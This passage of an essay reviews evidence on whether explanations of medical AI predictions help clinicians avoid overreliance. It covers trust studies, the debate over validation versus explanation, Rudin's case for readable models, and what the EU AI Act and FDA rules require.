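Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment that they excluded because people had designed its explanations by hand. It was larger than any of the six, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, and it found that heat maps did not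 reduce overreliance.

Both positive studies used unusual designs. One program presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of marking the image. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples are more promising than heat maps because they make clinicians compare alternatives. This is plausible, but the two studies included only 10 and 16 clinicians, and the participants in the review's most rigorous study of examples were not experts.

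A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Three of those 11 still reported overreliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

Evidence from everyday care is rarer still. Ud Din and colleagues classed four of their 51 studies as tests in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study reported a significant improvement across three centres. None of the 51 followed clinicians long enough to show whether they stop reading explanations or learn over time how much to trust a program.

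### Trust over time

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a program that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Explanations seemed most useful to them when a tool was new, a case was complex or a clinician was inexperienced. They expected later trust to depend more on whether the alerts had proved right than on the explanations.

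The researchers also showed the clinicians cases in which two explanation methods disagreed. For one patient, the first method listed the vital sign that had set off the alarm as the main factor, while the second did not list it. Such disagreement did not worry the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate. One nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong.

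That is a sensible way to use an alert, since its main purpose is to send someone to the bedside. A diagnosis is different, because the doctor may act on it without examining the patient again. Twelve of the 14 clinicians also said that their trust increased when an explanation agreed with their own thinking, and three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them.

Rahman and colleagues interviewed each clinician only once, so they could record only clinicians' expectations about how their trust would develop over time. Eleven participants had used decision support, but none of it was AI-driven, and the other three had worked with paper charts. Every alert in the exercise was also correct. The interviews therefore cannot show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm, or whether months of correct alerts would make them careless.

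Danish psychologists gave a similar account in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), after trying a program that uses questionnaires to predict which of four treatments suits a patient. They first worked out what the program was doing, then considered what could go wrong, and finally decided when they would rely on it. They would use it for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, if there were safeguards for suicide risk. The explanations helped because they listed evidence for and against each treatment, much as the psychologists would have done. But to keep trusting the program, the psychologists also wanted continuing data on its performance.

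### Validation or explanation

Those psychologists wanted both explanations and performance data, but researchers disagree about whether explanations add anything once a hospital has good performance data. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, analysed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

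Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made the best-known case against explaining single predictions to clinicians, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that a doctor usually cannot tell whether the explanation for one patient is sound, so she falls back on intuition. They want hospitals to demand rigorous validation in many different populations instead, though they think explanations are still useful to developers and auditors who study a model's behaviour over many cases. *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article on a talk Ghassemi gave in 2020, adds that doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs.

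The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports this view, since heat maps that showed a model was biased hardly helped clinicians resist its influence. Supporters also point out that doctors prescribe lithium and paracetamol without fully understanding how they work, because the drugs have proved effective.

Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen reply that a drug that works in a trial will often work elsewhere, but a classifier can fail at another hospital in the same city. For example, a program for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many images unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can compare a patient with the training population without an explanation, and that an explainable model can also fail to transfer. Their argument is stronger, because Zech and colleagues discovered that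 their pneumonia classifier did worse in Indiana by testing it there, and a doctor in Indiana could have learned that result without a heat map.

However, validation will miss a shortcut that works at every test site, because the shortcut won't lower the model's score. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026) recommends checking explanations as part of validation at new sites, since a model might keep its accuracy there while relying on different features. Auditors should do this checking, and Ghassemi and colleagues would have no reason to object to it.

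The best argument for giving doctors explanations is that they might help when a doctor and the program disagree. An accuracy figure is an average, and the doctor wants to know who is right about this patient. Suppose the program is right about 90 of 100 patients and the doctor about 80, with two possible diagnoses and independent errors. They will disagree about 26 patients, and the program will be right about 18 of them. If she has only the accuracy figures, her best choice is to follow the program every time, which gives 90 correct diagnoses. An explanation that let her recognise the other eight patients would raise the total to 98, but one that made her reject the program's advice at random would lower it. So far, experiments have given little reason to expect typical explanations to let doctors recognise those patients.

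Cinà, Röber and colleagues reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that Ghassemi's objection applies mostly to images. If a heat map marks a kidney, nobody knows whether the program recognised it as a kidney. But "glucose" and "body mass index" have clear meanings in a patient's record, so a doctor can consider whether they should matter. She might also notice a faulty reason and report it, which could reveal a problem that affects many patients.

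Naming the features removes one source of confusion. But a doctor who knows that glucose raised the predicted risk still doesn't know whether the program gave it the right weight, and a sensible list of features can accompany a wrong prediction. It is also unclear whether clinicians would report faulty reasons often enough to improve a model. The physicians who saw Jabbour's heat maps mostly did not act on a fault that the researchers considered obvious.

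Cinà and colleagues are more convincing when they call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. Thorough evaluation should be standard whether or not a model is explainable. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation that shows a model to be clinically implausible could stop it before a trial begins. They accept that explanations cannot replace an evaluation of performance. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) likewise argues that post hoc explanations are useful but not a complete solution. Both sides therefore support explanations for people who build and inspect models, and they disagree mainly about what a doctor should see beside each prediction.

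Blackman and Veerapen argue that a doctor who has other knowledge with which to judge treatment advice can manage without an explanation, while a doctor who has none can't judge the explanation either. This leaves out doctors who know enough to judge the reason for an answer but not the answer itself. Someone who can't decide whether an X-ray shows pneumonia can still see that a metal token in the image is not evidence of it. The argument also doesn't apply when an explanation leads to new evidence, for example by linking to a guideline that the doctor can check.

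### Models that are readable from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or Caruana's curves, rather than black boxes with or without explanations. Like Afroogh and colleagues after her, she argues that a post hoc explanation can never be completely faithful to the model. If explanations are correct 90% of the time, a user does not know which 10% are wrong and so cannot fully trust any of them.

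An explanation can predict a model's output accurately and still be wrong about how the model produced it. Rudin gives the example of software that predicts whether a person will be arrested again, which might use age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a second model based on race could imitate the first fairly well, leading people to conclude wrongly that the first used race. Similarly, an explanation in a hospital might name a patient's age when the classifier had used kidney function, which tends to decline with age.

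Rudin also gives practical reasons. A doctor often knows something that is not in the database, and she can account for it more easily if she can see how a score was calculated. Complicated models also make data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS, which predicts rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs, and if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). When a black box fails, its developers have to troubleshoot both it and the model that explains it.

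Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, such as age and blood pressure. Her claim addresses the usual objection to these models, which is that they are less accurate and a less accurate diagnosis can harm patients. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. She also reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS.

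Blackman and Veerapen reply that readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is true, but it does not contradict Rudin, who denies only that a readable model must be less accurate. It also does not show how large the loss of accuracy would be in practice. For Caruana's pneumonia data the loss seems to have been small or absent, and MedicalPatchNet, which scores each square of an X-ray separately, had almost the same AUC as an ordinary network. Developers can measure the difference for each task. Cinà and colleagues, who otherwise defend explanation methods, also recommend a simple readable model whenever possible.

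The harder problem for Rudin's proposal is that people may overlook a readable model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, an experiment cited by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, lay people estimating apartment prices were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see the model's formula. Doctors might react differently, but a readable model guarantees only that the reasons it shows are the ones it uses. The researchers in Caruana's study found the asthma problem because they had time to examine every curve, whereas a doctor seeing one patient might accept "asthma: lower risk" along with everything else on the screen.

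Image models are also harder to make readable, and even prototype networks and MedicalPatchNet remain partly opaque. Rudin's advice is therefore easiest to follow for risk scores based on patient records, and it helps the people who choose and correct a model more than those who read its individual predictions.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the EU's device rules. This includes most diagnostic software. Article 13 requires developers to make such systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. The article does not prescribe a method of explanation, such as heat maps or feature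 weights.

Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This requirement comes closest to a rule about reliance, but it concerns awareness, and a clinician who is aware of automation bias can still follow wrong advice.

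Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, including the role AI played. It covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage, but not ordinary diagnostic devices. The organisation that used the system must give the explanation to the affected person, so a hospital could comply without showing its doctors a feature attribution.

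The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14. These duties will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from December 2, 2027, and to products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where the duties would not apply to them directly.

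In the United States, explanations can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program. Under a 2016 law, some decision support software is not a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language the program's intended use, its algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results. A program that suggests a drug and links to the relevant guideline might qualify for this exemption. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a chest X-ray classifier cannot qualify even with good explanations.

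None of these rules requires developers to prove that explanations help clinicians accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The FDA does expect developers of some programs that find and diagnose lesions to test whether readers perform better with the software. But software can pass such a test because of its predictions alone, as the neurosurgeons' results illustrate. Ud Din and colleagues warn regulators that the evidence does not support assuming that any explanation makes AI safer. Cinà and colleagues suggest letting developers choose their explanation method but requiring them to justify the choice.

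A 2026 editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, describes the kind of study that could justify giving clinicians explanations. Clinicians would see the same predictions with and without explanations, and researchers would measure their time, their workload, and how often they detected errors, accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Developers who already run reader studies for the FDA could do this by adding a group that sees the predictions without the explanations.
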